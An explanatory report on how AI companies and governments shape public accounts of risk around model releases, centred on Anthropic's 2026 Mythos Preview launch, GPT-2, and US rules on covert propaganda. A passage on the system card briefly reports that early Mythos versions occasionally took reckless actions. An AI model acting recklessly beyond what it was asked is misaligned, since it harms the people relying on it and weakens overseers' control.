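# How AI companies and governments shape public accounts of risk around model releases

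## How frontier AI models are released and who speaks about their risks

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the best capability of its time. A few companies build such models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. To release one, a company tests it, usually lets some outsiders test it, and decides who may use it. The company then publishes an announcement and a system card, a document describing the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Journalists write about these documents and officials respond to them. In 2026 the US government also became directly involved in the releases.

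A release usually comes with some account of how dangerous the model is, to whom, and what people should do about it. When made public, such an account is a risk narrative, whether it is an accurate warning or a misleading reassurance. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview, argued roughly that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, that banks, medical records and power grids depended on software with such flaws, and that defenders should therefore get to use the model before attackers had anything like it.

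### Who speaks

- Developers write the announcement and the system card, and their executives talk to reporters.
- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models for the US Commerce Department under voluntary agreements with developers.
- UK AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, tests models for the British government and publishes results under its own name, in order, as the AI Security Institute puts it, to "help inform how governments prepare for frontier AI".
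- ONCD, the White House Office of the National Cyber Director, has only a few dozen staff but reportedly led much of the drafting of the June 2026 order on AI, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*
- The NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, has a director who decides which models count as covered frontier models, meaning those powerful enough for the government's voluntary pre-release review.
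- Outside evaluators, such as the research groups METR and Epoch AI, test models at a developer's invitation or work from public data.
- Journalists work from the documents, from interviews, and from sources who often stay anonymous.

### One release from start to finish

Claude Mythos Preview makes a convenient example, because Anthropic published a system card of more than 200 pages for a model that almost nobody could use. (The company has since built stronger ones, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 among them.)

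The release process starts inside the company. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early signs in training suggested the model was very capable, and for the first time the company held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before allowing wide internal use. Employees got an early version on February 24, six weeks before the announcement. In testing, the model found and exploited, without human help, zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers) in major operating systems and web browsers.

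At this stage the developer holds all the evidence, and some of it is becoming less objective. Mythos Preview solved every challenge that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public set of security puzzles, in all ten trials, so the test could no longer show how much the model had improved. Anthropic acknowledged relying more on trends, staff reports and judgement. It did so when assessing whether AI had begun to speed up AI research. On the company's internal index, its models had recently been improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where one divides the period. Anthropic concluded that AI assistance did not explain the acceleration. It gave four reasons, and the most direct was that the researchers involved had said so in interviews. This was also the evidence the company was "least able to substantiate publicly", since the details would reveal its research. Anthropic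 gave external reviewers more detail, but everyone else must decide whether to trust its conclusion.

Outsiders also evaluate models before release, a practice called pre-deployment testing. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to METR, Epoch AI and other groups, including government organisations. It reported some of their findings in its own card, in places crediting only "external partners".

A tester who publishes separately from the developer gives the public a second account of a model's risks, as the UK AI Security Institute did with *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The evaluation included a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. The simulated network had no active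 defenders, though, and the institute wrote that it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

Government testers get access to unreleased models only if the developer agrees. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release. CAISI's agreements with American developers are also voluntary. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, reports in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models that remained unreleased. Developers frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so CAISI's staff can see behaviour that ordinary users don't. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and some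 findings from those tests may never become public.

Once it has the results, the company can release the model to everyone, keep it to itself, or choose a restricted release, which gives only selected users access, either permanently or before a wider release. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to eleven named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. In June, it gave access to about 150 more (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

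Anthropic did not make this decision under a published rule. It has a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, but stated in a footnote to the system card that the policy did not require the restriction. In the same card, the company judged catastrophic risks from the model to be low. These positions are compatible because the restriction was about cyberattacks, while the risks rated under the policy concerned chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research. Still, a newspaper could write a frightening headline or a calm one from the same document, and outsiders have no threshold for judging whether the company decided rightly.

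Two months later Anthropic released a model of this class, Fable 5, for general use. It shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, but its safeguards pass certain cybersecurity, biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). If the safeguards held, ordinary users could try the model but not the abilities that had caused the worry. Axios' account of the safety testing behind the launch relied on an Anthropic executive, Dianne Penn, who described internal evaluations and adversarial testing by outsiders.

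Anthropic's April announcement is limited as evidence because readers could examine only a small sample of the flaws at the time and had to take the company's word for the total. Anthropic claimed that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described three that maintainers had already fixed, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The maintainers of the affected software could check those. For many others, the company published only a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a text that would almost certainly change if the text changed. Once Anthropic releases the text, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had written that text by April 7. Until then, the hash doesn't show whether the flaw is real or serious. Anthropic had a good reason to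 withhold the details, since details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers.

Anthropic also published a risk report on the model with some passages redacted. It promised to show those passages to some external reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate.

Journalists then turn this material into news, and they can draw conflicting stories from the same document. UK AISI had described Mythos Preview as "a step up over previous frontier models". Computing presented the evaluation as cause for alarm under the headline *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. Tom Quinn, writing about the same evaluation for the news site Digit, thought it was too early to judge. Both accounts had some basis in the evaluation, since the model completed an attack but faced no defenders.

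Officials react too, and they often know things that the public does not. Anthropic said in its announcement that it had been in "ongoing discussions with US government officials" about the model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent convened the chief executives of the largest banks the same day, according to Horizon. White House officials also briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for vetting new models in the week of April 27, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

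The plans became an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, agencies develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, and the NSA director uses it to designate covered frontier models. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, the organisations cleared to use it ahead of the public. The order may not be read as authorising a mandatory licence. It provides for nondisclosure terms to protect the developer's secrets, and these terms also limit what officials can later say about the model.

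The public cannot read the resulting framework. In August, outsiders did not know which models it covered, what its thresholds were or who the trusted partners were, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), and CBS News found the text still unpublished on September 10. The government now has its own evidence about the strongest models and its own standard for judging them, but outsiders cannot check either.

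### Why the public depends on the developer's account

Sceptics can run a model themselves when it is on general sale, but otherwise they need the developer's figures, reports from people with access, or evidence of the model's effects in the world.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) shows how far those substitutes go. Epoch AI tried to weigh all the public evidence on Mythos Preview by combining about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, taking a good share of the scores from developers' own documents. It estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the previous trend on exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. The 90% confidence interval was 3 to 13 months, and even the low end would be a real jump.

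Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. This increase does not establish how much better the model was at finding flaws, because Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily audited code library, the search produced one low-severity vulnerability and four false positives.

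Epoch AI also clarified that there were two versions of Mythos Preview, which few people without access could have noticed. Some testers had used an early version, close in cyber ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one in April. Sceptics who saw little difference between the two companies' models were often right about the version they were discussing. The difference between versions probably also explains why UK AISI first reported that Mythos Preview could not complete a simulated network called Cooling Tower, and later reported that the April version had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

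So the dependence is not total, and it weakens with time. But Epoch AI published nine weeks after the announcement, long after Bessent had met the bankers and after the president had signed his order. Epoch AI is also not entirely an outsider, since it was one of Anthropic's pre-release testers. Other researchers examine the companies' documents rather than the models. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for transparency and verifiability.

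### Coordination, briefing and records

If developers and officials both hold evidence that the public lacks, it matters whether they decide together what to tell the public. Message coordination is an agreement between a company and a government about what to say in public, when, or through whom. How much did companies and governments coordinate their messages around the 2026 releases? Reporters have documented many meetings between them, but meetings alone don't show message coordination.

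Coordination can be hard to distinguish from an ordinary government briefing, which gives officials information so that they can decide or act. The same people may meet for either purpose, and Anthropic's mention of "ongoing discussions" fits both.

A calendar entry would prove only that company staff and officials met. Better evidence that they coordinated their public statements would be a press line both sides had approved or a draft announcement with an official's edits on it. Testing agreements are also worth checking because they may contain terms on who can publish what.

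### The events of 2026 in outline

- April 7: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and gives it only to chosen partners.
- June 2: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, the basis for voluntary government review of covered frontier models.
- June: The government effectively takes Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market through export controls, as Forlini (2026) recounts in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, and OpenAI limits the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.
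- August: The White House completes its review framework and keeps the text from the public.
- September: AI companies issue public warnings about the risks of advanced AI.

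## What separates a government briefing from narrative management

A company that briefs officials about a dangerous model before the public hears of it may be giving them time to prepare. It may also want them to repeat its account. That would be narrative management, which means choosing timing, framing, messengers or omissions to steer what the public believes.

One meeting can serve as both a government briefing and narrative management, so examining each message that comes out of it is more useful than labeling the meeting. Outsiders can sometimes observe the following.

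| What to check | Closer to a briefing | Closer to narrative management |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | People who can act on the information | People whose main use is to repeat it |
| Consistency | Officials and the public get the same overall assessment | Officials and the public get different assessments |
| Timing and wording | A decision or a repair sets the date, and each side writes its own statement | The news cycle sets the date, or one side writes the other's lines |
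| Source | The audience can tell who supplied the claim | The claim seems to come from someone independent |
| Unfavourable evidence | Failed tests and doubts appear beside the striking results | Only results that support the message appear |

Some departures from the middle column are harmless. For example, officials may need details of an unpatched software flaw that the public should not have yet. It is harder to justify telling officials that a model is an emergency while telling customers that it is under control. Omissions can also come from haste or lack of space, so a charge of narrative management needs some evidence of purpose, usually from internal messages.

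### Alone, in parallel, by agreement or under pressure

If a company and an official both warn in the same week that a new model is dangerous, the two warnings could have come about in four ways.

- The company acted alone. It chose its own words and date, and officials either read the announcement with everyone else or got advance notice without any say in it. The official's warning was a reaction.
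- Both had their own reasons to give the same warning. A developer may gain if people think its model is powerful, and a security agency may gain if people think the threat is serious. Both may also have read the same test results and be right. Similar wording is weak evidence of anything more, because people who have read the same system card tend to borrow its phrases.
- They coordinated the message. An agreement of this kind tends to leave traces, such as an hour of publication that both sides had accepted.
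- Officials pressed the company. It gave the warning they wanted because it feared losing a contract or an export licence. The text may be identical to one that both sides wrote willingly, so the evidence to look for is what officials said would happen if the company refused. American law on coercion asks much the same thing.

Whether two parties agreed on a message is a separate question from whether the message misleads. If a company and a cybersecurity agency publish a joint warning that includes the model's failures, they have coordinated their message without misleading anyone. A company acting alone can mislead a great many people by leaving out the tests its model failed.

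### The American rule against covert propaganda

American law deals with one part of this, the government's own spending. Since 1951, federal spending laws have banned using federal money for "publicity or propaganda" that Congress has not authorised. The fiscal year 2026 version covers money that agencies spend "directly or indirectly, including by private contractor", according to *There Are No Federal Funds for Propaganda* (2026), an explainer from the advocacy group Protect Democracy.

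The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, objects in its legal opinions to agency material that is purely partisan, that glorifies an agency or its officials, or that is covert propaganda. GAO's *Department of Defense-Retired Military Officers as Media Analysts* (2009) gives the test for covert propaganda. An agency breaks the rule if its communication misleads people about where it came from, or if the agency conceals that it sponsored the communication, because the public may then think an independent party has endorsed the agency's position. In 1987, for instance, GAO ruled against the State Department for paying consultants and writers to support its Central America policy in articles that newspaper readers took for the work of outsiders.

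An agency's disclosure has to reach its intended audience. Poling (2005), in *Video News Releases*, explained this to a Senate committee on GAO's behalf, using videos that the Department of Health and Human Services had made about a new Medicare drug benefit. A contractor posing as a journalist narrated two of them and signed off "In Washington, I'm Karen Ryan reporting." Television stations had ways of knowing that the department was the source, though some misread the label, but viewers had no way to tell. GAO ruled that the finished stories broke the law, whether or not their content was objectionable. The department had also sent footage for stations to edit into their own reports. GAO allowed that because the stations were the intended audience and the department had told them who made it.

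These cases often involve a paid messenger. In *Department of Education--Contract to Obtain Services of Armstrong Williams* (2005), GAO ruled against the department for hiring a commentator to talk regularly about an education law without making sure that his audiences knew it was paying him. But an agency can also break the rule with volunteers. In 2014 the Environmental Protection Agency wrote a message supporting its clean water rule and used the platform Thunderclap to let supporters post it from their own social media accounts. The posts did not name the agency as the author, and GAO's *Environmental Protection Agency--Application of Publicity or Propaganda and Anti-Lobbying Provisions* (2015) treated them as covert propaganda.

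By the same reasoning, an agency that wrote a warning about an AI model for a company to publish as its own would probably break the rule, even if every word was true. If a company wrote the warning and an official read it out, the rule would probably not apply, because the audience would know that the government was speaking. But the public would still not know who wrote it. The rule also does not apply to what a company spends on its own publicity. It covers only a small share of the ways a company and a government might shape a risk narrative together.

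The executive branch also disputes GAO's reading. The Justice Department's *Whether Appropriations May Be Used for Informational Video News Releases* (2005) advised agencies that the ban on covert propaganda applies only to communications that advocate a viewpoint, and that GAO's contrary opinion did not bind them. If officials wrote a dry notice of a model's test scores and a company published it under its own name, GAO would look at the hidden authorship, while the Justice Department would ask whether the notice advocated a viewpoint.

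An agency that spends money on propaganda also violates the Antideficiency Act, which forbids spending that Congress has not approved. Protect Democracy notes that employees who do so knowingly face up to two years in prison. But GAO has "rarely found violations", because it gives agencies wide discretion to explain and defend their policies. After the Thunderclap ruling, the EPA (2016) wrote to GAO about "alleged violations" and described the campaign as an effort to educate the public. The rule is still in use. In March 2026, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked GAO to widen a review of Department of Homeland Security videos that they considered partisan.

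### The Pentagon's television analysts

The Defense Department once ran a large influence programme that passed GAO's test. Between 2002 and 2008 it courted retired officers whom television networks presented as independent military analysts. Barstow (2008) exposed the programme in The New York Times after the newspaper sued for the records. In internal documents, officials called the analysts "message force multipliers" who would deliver the administration's themes "in the form of their own opinions".

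The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of Matters Related to the Office of the Assistant Secretary* (2011) identified 74 participants and 147 events. Most of the events were conference calls with senior officials, but 22 were meetings at the Pentagon and 11 were trips to Iraq or to the detention centre at Guantánamo Bay.

The department picked these men largely for their influence on others. Torie Clarke, who ran its public affairs office when the programme began, believed that people are swayed most by voices that seem authoritative and independent. One of her aides told Barstow that in 2002 the team decided to make the case for war mainly through the analysts, ahead of journalists. The department often timed its briefings to the news. In April 2006, after several retired generals publicly attacked the defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, he told aides to summon the analysts.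 One aide suggested a short delay so that those on the West Coast could attend, but Rumsfeld's office wanted the meeting fast, "for impact on the current story".

Officials did not always tell the analysts what they were telling each other. During the analysts' tour of Iraq in September 2003, briefers assured them that the country needed no more American troops and that the insurgency was on the run. L. Paul Bremer, the senior American administrator there, later wrote that he had privately warned the White House that the United States had about half the soldiers it needed. He also recalled telling the president of "a growing and sophisticated threat" at a private dinner during the analysts' tour.

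GAO nevertheless concluded in 2009 that the programme was lawful. It had "no doubt" that the department had tried to influence public opinion, but it found no payments for favourable commentary and no attempt to hide the programme. The department's handouts carried its name, and the analysts chose their own words on air, unlike Karen Ryan, who read a script. But their viewers were still in much the same position as hers, because they could not tell which of an analyst's opinions came from Pentagon talking points.

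The evidence that the department was open about the programme is mixed. GAO cited an email telling staff to post the transcript of one call online and send it to reporters, which counts in the department's favour. It also reasoned that the public seemed to know of the programme, citing a front-page New York Times story of April 16, 2006, but by then the programme was three and a half years old. Barstow reported that a front-page story that same Sunday came from a leak, and that officials then scrambled to make the Rumsfeld meeting look routine. He also reported that officials told participants not to quote their briefers directly or describe their contacts with the Pentagon, whereas GAO found only a rule against naming individual sources.

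The Department of Defense's inspector general, its internal watchdog, published a first report in January 2009 that cleared the analysts of gaining any competitive advantage for the military contractors that employed them. It withdrew the report in May because its methods could not have produced the evidence needed to tell whether the analysts had done so. Its final report, in 2011, found that the programme had complied with the department's policies. The inspector general identified 43 analysts with ties to contractors and questioned 35 of them. It found none who had profited through those ties, though this finding relied mainly on the analysts' own answers.

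Investigators also examined whether the Pentagon had punished critics. They concluded that one analyst, Barry McCaffrey, had probably stopped receiving invitations because of his criticism. William Cowan, a Fox News analyst, had told Barstow he was thrown out for criticising the war on air in August 2005. The Department of Defense Inspector General did not accept this, because records showed that Cowan declined invitations after that date and that officials still listed him as an analyst months later.

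Neither inquiry settled whether the Pentagon had used the analysts as "surrogates" to deliver propaganda. The inspector general declined to examine the question because GAO had already found no violation, but GAO had considered only whether the department's spending broke the law. GAO left the question of whether the analysts had told viewers about their business ties to the broadcasting regulator, which had still not finished its investigation in November 2011.

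The analysts' own motives also varied. Many agreed with the administration before anyone briefed them, and some believed that gloomy reporting had lost the Vietnam War, so much of their commentary would have been favourable anyway. Others held back out of fear, without anyone having to threaten them. Timur Eads, a Fox analyst who worked for a military contractor, admitted to Barstow that he had sometimes kept quiet on television in case "some four-star could call up and say, 'Kill that contract.'"

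In at least one case the records come close to showing message coordination. On the day Rumsfeld ordered the April 2006 meeting, two of the analysts were writing a newspaper article defending him. One of them, Paul Vallely, asked the Pentagon for input, and Rumsfeld's office sent talking points and statistics. An official reported that afternoon that "Vallely is going to use the numbers," but readers of the article would have had no way to know that Rumsfeld's office had supplied material for it.

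### How true statements can mislead

Some of what officials told the analysts was wrong, above all about Iraq's weapons, but accurate information can also steer people. In June 2005, after Amnesty International had condemned the Guantánamo detention centre, the Pentagon flew about ten analysts there for a day. Officials briefed them on how much the government had spent on improvements, the abuse that guards endured and the rights of detainees. The next morning one of the analysts, Montgomery Meigs, told NBC viewers about "over $100 million of new construction". Barstow did not dispute the figure, but new construction does not rule out the mistreatment of prisoners that critics had complained about.

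A statement like this works because listeners also draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. If an expert comes back from a prison and mentions only the buildings, viewers tend to assume that the expert saw nothing worse. That is reasonable only if the expert was free to look around, rather than shown what the hosts chose, and had no reason to keep quiet about bad news. Some bad news did reach the analysts on the 2003 tour of Iraq, where one officer told them that Iraqi soldiers "can't shoot". Vallely said on Fox News, "You can't believe the progress," but he later told Barstow that it was clear even during the tour that things were "going south".

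Anyone describing the UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos Preview also has to choose which details to include. A company could mention only that the model completed the simulated attack if it wanted to seem powerful, or only the failed attempts and the lack of defenders in the simulation if it wanted to reassure its customers.

One objection is that every speaker chooses what to include, so this definition would count all public communication as narrative management. The objection has some merit, since GAO accepts that agencies may argue for their policies, and nobody expects a press release to be as balanced as an audit. The usual remedy is for the audience to know who is speaking and allow for the bias. That works well when people can look up what the speaker left out, but they often can't after a restricted release.

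### How much a piece of evidence should count

Outsiders rarely have access to companies' or officials' emails, so they must rely on limited evidence, such as an official's speech that came at a convenient time. Bayes' rule offers a way to decide how much each piece of evidence should change their minds. Evidence should raise their confidence in an explanation only to the extent that it is more likely if the explanation is true than if it is false.

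The numbers in this example are invented. An investigator initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a company and a government agreed on their messages about a launch. Then an official issues a warning about the model in launch week. The investigator estimates an 80% chance of such a warning if they had agreed, and a 60% chance if they had not, since officials often comment on important launches anyway.

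Now picture 1,000 launches of this kind. In 300 of them the two sides agreed, and 240 of those brought a warning. In the other 700 they did not, and 420 of those brought a warning as well. That makes 660 launches with a warning, of which 240 involved an agreement:

240 / (240 + 420) ≈ 36%

The warning raises the estimate only from 30% to 36%, even though it is what we would expect if the two sides had agreed.

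Suppose instead that the investigator searches both sides' files and finds a press statement that they edited together. The investigator puts the chance of finding one at 50% if they had agreed and 1% if they had not. The 1% leaves room for misreadings, such as a draft on which an official corrected only the spelling of names. Out of the same 1,000 launches, 150 with an agreement and 7 without would produce such a find:

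150 / (150 + 7) ≈ 96%

The jointly edited statement is strong evidence that the two sides agreed because it would rarely turn up if they hadn't. That holds even though, in this example, half of the searches find no such statement for launches where they did agree.

The starting figure matters too. A sceptic who began at 5% would reach only about 7% after the official's warning, and about 72% after the discovery of the edited statement. People who disagree about how often companies and governments collude will still disagree after a launch-week warning, but a strong document should bring their views much closer together.

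An investigator can easily count the same evidence several times. If five officials give warnings and the investigator treats each as a separate clue of the same strength, the estimated probability that they agreed on a message rises from 30% to about 64%. But if all five attended the same briefing, the last four warnings add very little, because the officials would probably sound alike whether or not anyone had agreed on a message.

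A search that finds nothing is also evidence. With these numbers, an investigator who searched the files and found no jointly edited statement should lower the estimate from 30% to about 18%. If nobody has been able to look, the estimate should stay at about 30%.

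## How a single company presents risk at a launch

A developer can shape the public account of a model's risks without help from any government official. It decides which of the model's abilities to describe first, which figures to publish, who gets access and whom to quote. Outsiders can study these choices without access to internal messages by comparing the announcement with the technical documents behind it and with what happened afterwards.

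### OpenAI and GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, but withheld the full model. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and produce spam and abuse in bulk. OpenAI published a technical paper and a version less than a tenth the size, but not the training data or code.

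OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement was more hesitant than its reputation suggests. It never used the phrase "too dangerous to release", which critics still attach to the model. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment, wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model. It also disclosed that staff had picked the sample texts by hand, and that even on familiar topics the model wrote something reasonable only about half the time.

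OpenAI gave much less evidence of the danger itself. It published a table of scores on language tests, but no measurement of misuse, such as a trial of whether readers believed the model's fake news. It introduced its list of malicious uses with "We can also imagine". The digital rights group EFF left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but objected to "hinting about dangers without backing them up". Other critics accused the company of seeking hype. The argument was about the consequences of the model's ability to write, which was real. The researcher who discussed the hype accusation in KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern, had been "pretty shocked" by how good the writing was.

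OpenAI then released the model in stages. In May 2019 it published a version with 345 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and shared the larger versions with partners in AI and security. It released a version with 774 million parameters in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. By then OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it conceded that it could not know of every threat. The danger may have been small all along, or nine months of warning may have reduced it. The outcome could not settle which explanation was right, because OpenAI had not said in February how much misuse would support either one.

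Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, had released his own institute's language model in stages. He told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, answered that the field would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them. Clark, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, who all co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement, later helped found Anthropic.

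### Which danger Anthropic put first

In its April 2026 system card, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as well ahead of its predecessors in software engineering, reasoning and research assistance. But the public announcement, Project Glasswing, was almost entirely about the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, which was largely why the company restricted access.

In the announcement, Anthropic was also selective about who might cause harm. It wrote about criminals and attackers backed by China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, but not about the model's own lapses. It described those in the system card, where it reported that early versions had occasionally taken reckless actions and warned that its current methods "could easily be inadequate" to prevent catastrophic behaviour by much more advanced systems. Anthropic did not hide this, since both documents were public on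 the same day. But someone who read only the announcement would have learned just about a powerful tool that a careful company was keeping out of the wrong hands.

Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills, so even within cybersecurity Anthropic could choose which to emphasize. Near the top of its announcement, it said the model had found "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities". But according to Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, the company had been most concerned in testing by the model's ability to turn flaws into working attacks and join them into complete chains.

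The evidence for exploitation was also better. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, a technical post published the same day, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment on flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. The previous model, Opus 4.6, had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. They also ran the models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source projects and graded the worst crash each could cause from tier 1 to tier 5, which meant full control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached tier 3 only once and went no higher, while Mythos Preview reached tier 5 on ten fully patched targets.

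In both tests an older model attempted the same task, so readers could see how much had changed. The "thousands" had no such baseline.

### What got lost between the technical post and the announcement

Anthropic's announcement gave three examples of flaws, one of them in FFmpeg, a program that many services use to handle video. It said the flaw was 16 years old and was in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching it. Carlini and colleagues added that it was "not a critical severity vulnerability" and that turning it into a working attack would probably be hard. The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD let an attacker crash a machine remotely, which is serious but much less so than taking it over.

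The technical post was candid in other places too. Carlini and colleagues reported that the run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but explained that this figure only made sense in hindsight, because the whole search took about a thousand runs and cost nearly $20,000. They described a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers apart, for which the model failed to build a working exploit. They also acknowledged that withholding details made some of their claims "difficult to verify".

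Some important claims had very little evidence behind them. To show that non-experts could use the model for attacks, Anthropic wrote that its engineers without security training had asked for exploits overnight and found working ones in the morning. It did not say how many engineers had tried, or how often they had failed. Those figures matter a good deal for judging the danger, because a tool that helps only experts adds fewer attackers than one anybody can use.

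As evidence of how severe the unpublished flaws were, Anthropic cited a sample of 198 of the model's reports that outside contractors had reviewed by hand. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. If that rate held for the rest, Anthropic would have found more than a thousand further critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones. But the company was sending its most severe findings to reviewers first, so the 198 were probably not typical.

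### Whom Anthropic admitted and whom it quoted

The choice of partners made sense for security, since companies such as Apple, Microsoft and Cisco maintain software that much of the world depends on. The terms limited their use of the model to cybersecurity work. The choice also determined who could speak about the model from experience, and Anthropic used its partners' assessments in the announcement. Some partners had a commercial interest in the model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were to offer it to participants through their cloud services, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell protection against cyberattacks.

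Not everyone praised this. Epoch AI reported that the lead maintainer of curl, where the search had found one minor vulnerability, wrote that he saw "no evidence" that the model was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

Anthropic quoted outside assessments selectively in its progress update of May 22. It quoted the security company XBOW on Mythos Preview's "absolutely unprecedented precision" and reported that the model was the first to complete both of UK AISI's simulated attacks. It did not mention that some attempts had failed or that the simulations had no defenders. But it also volunteered that maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to them, and that some had asked it to slow down because they could not keep up.

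### The charge of marketing by fear

Critics describe a pattern that does not depend on Anthropic having lied. They say a company announces a danger that only it can measure, and has a respectable reason for withholding most of the evidence. The press then repeats the claim, which makes the company look more capable and more responsible than its rivals some weeks before it sells the product.

Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety researcher, pointed to omissions, including the false-positive rate, the share of reported flaws that turn out not to be flaws. Without that figure, a count of findings means little, because a tool can produce any number of false alarms. Carlini and colleagues had reported no false positives among the FFmpeg crashes, which software can check automatically, but they used their 198 reviewed reports to measure agreement about severity, not the false-positive rate.

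The security expert Bruce Schneier called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" in his post *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He thought reporters had turned Anthropic's claims into common wisdom by repeating them uncritically, and that the company's refusal to release details amounted to "trust us". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, accused Anthropic of marketing by fear. OpenAI competes with Anthropic and had itself withheld GPT-2.

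In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of this class, to the public. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* (2026), took the release as proof of a routine: "Scare, hype, release." He noted that some of the same people had written the GPT-2 announcement, and that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the April warnings. He could have made a stronger argument from the timing. On May 22, less than three weeks before the release, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent the misuse of such models.

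### What the evidence showed by December

In its replies, Anthropic relies largely on a public dashboard that counts the flaws its models have found in open-source software. Coopersmith (2026) copied the dashboard's first figures to a security mailing list in May, in a post titled *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Anthropic (2026) last updated the page on November 2.

| Open-source findings | May 22 | November 2 |
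|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found, before review | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Judged real, as a share of those reviewed | 90.6% | 94.2% |

The two columns are not strictly comparable. The November figures cover all of Anthropic's models, but the May figure for flaws judged real covers only those the model had rated high or critical.

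The evidence on false alarms favours Anthropic. The security firms that did most of the checking worked under contract to the company, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a real flaw generously, counting duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. Even so, a model whose findings were mostly false could not have come near 90%. Khlaaf was right that the figure was missing in April, but it turned out to be good. It excludes 3,225 of the 5,087 flaws reported by November, which went straight to maintainers without the outside check.

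The critics were closer to right about severity. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 to be real flaws and agreed that 1,094 of those, about 69%, were high or critical. The 89% agreement in April had been too optimistic a guide. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, compared the ratings that the model and the maintainers gave the same flaws. The model put 91.5% of them in the top two grades, and the maintainers put 51.3% there.

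Anthropic's claim of "thousands" of serious flaws is still plausible. In May, the company projected that the search up to that point would yield nearly 3,900 in open-source software, and its partners counted more than ten thousand in their own software. But the company's figure was an extrapolation, and outsiders cannot check the partners' count.

Schneier found it "weird" that almost none of the flaws had been patched. A large part of the reason is that the maintainers, often volunteers, were already struggling with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports. Programmers also usually get about 90 days to fix a flaw before its details become public, and in May many of those periods had barely begun. The proportion patched has since doubled, but it is still low for a project whose purpose was to get flaws fixed before attackers could find them.

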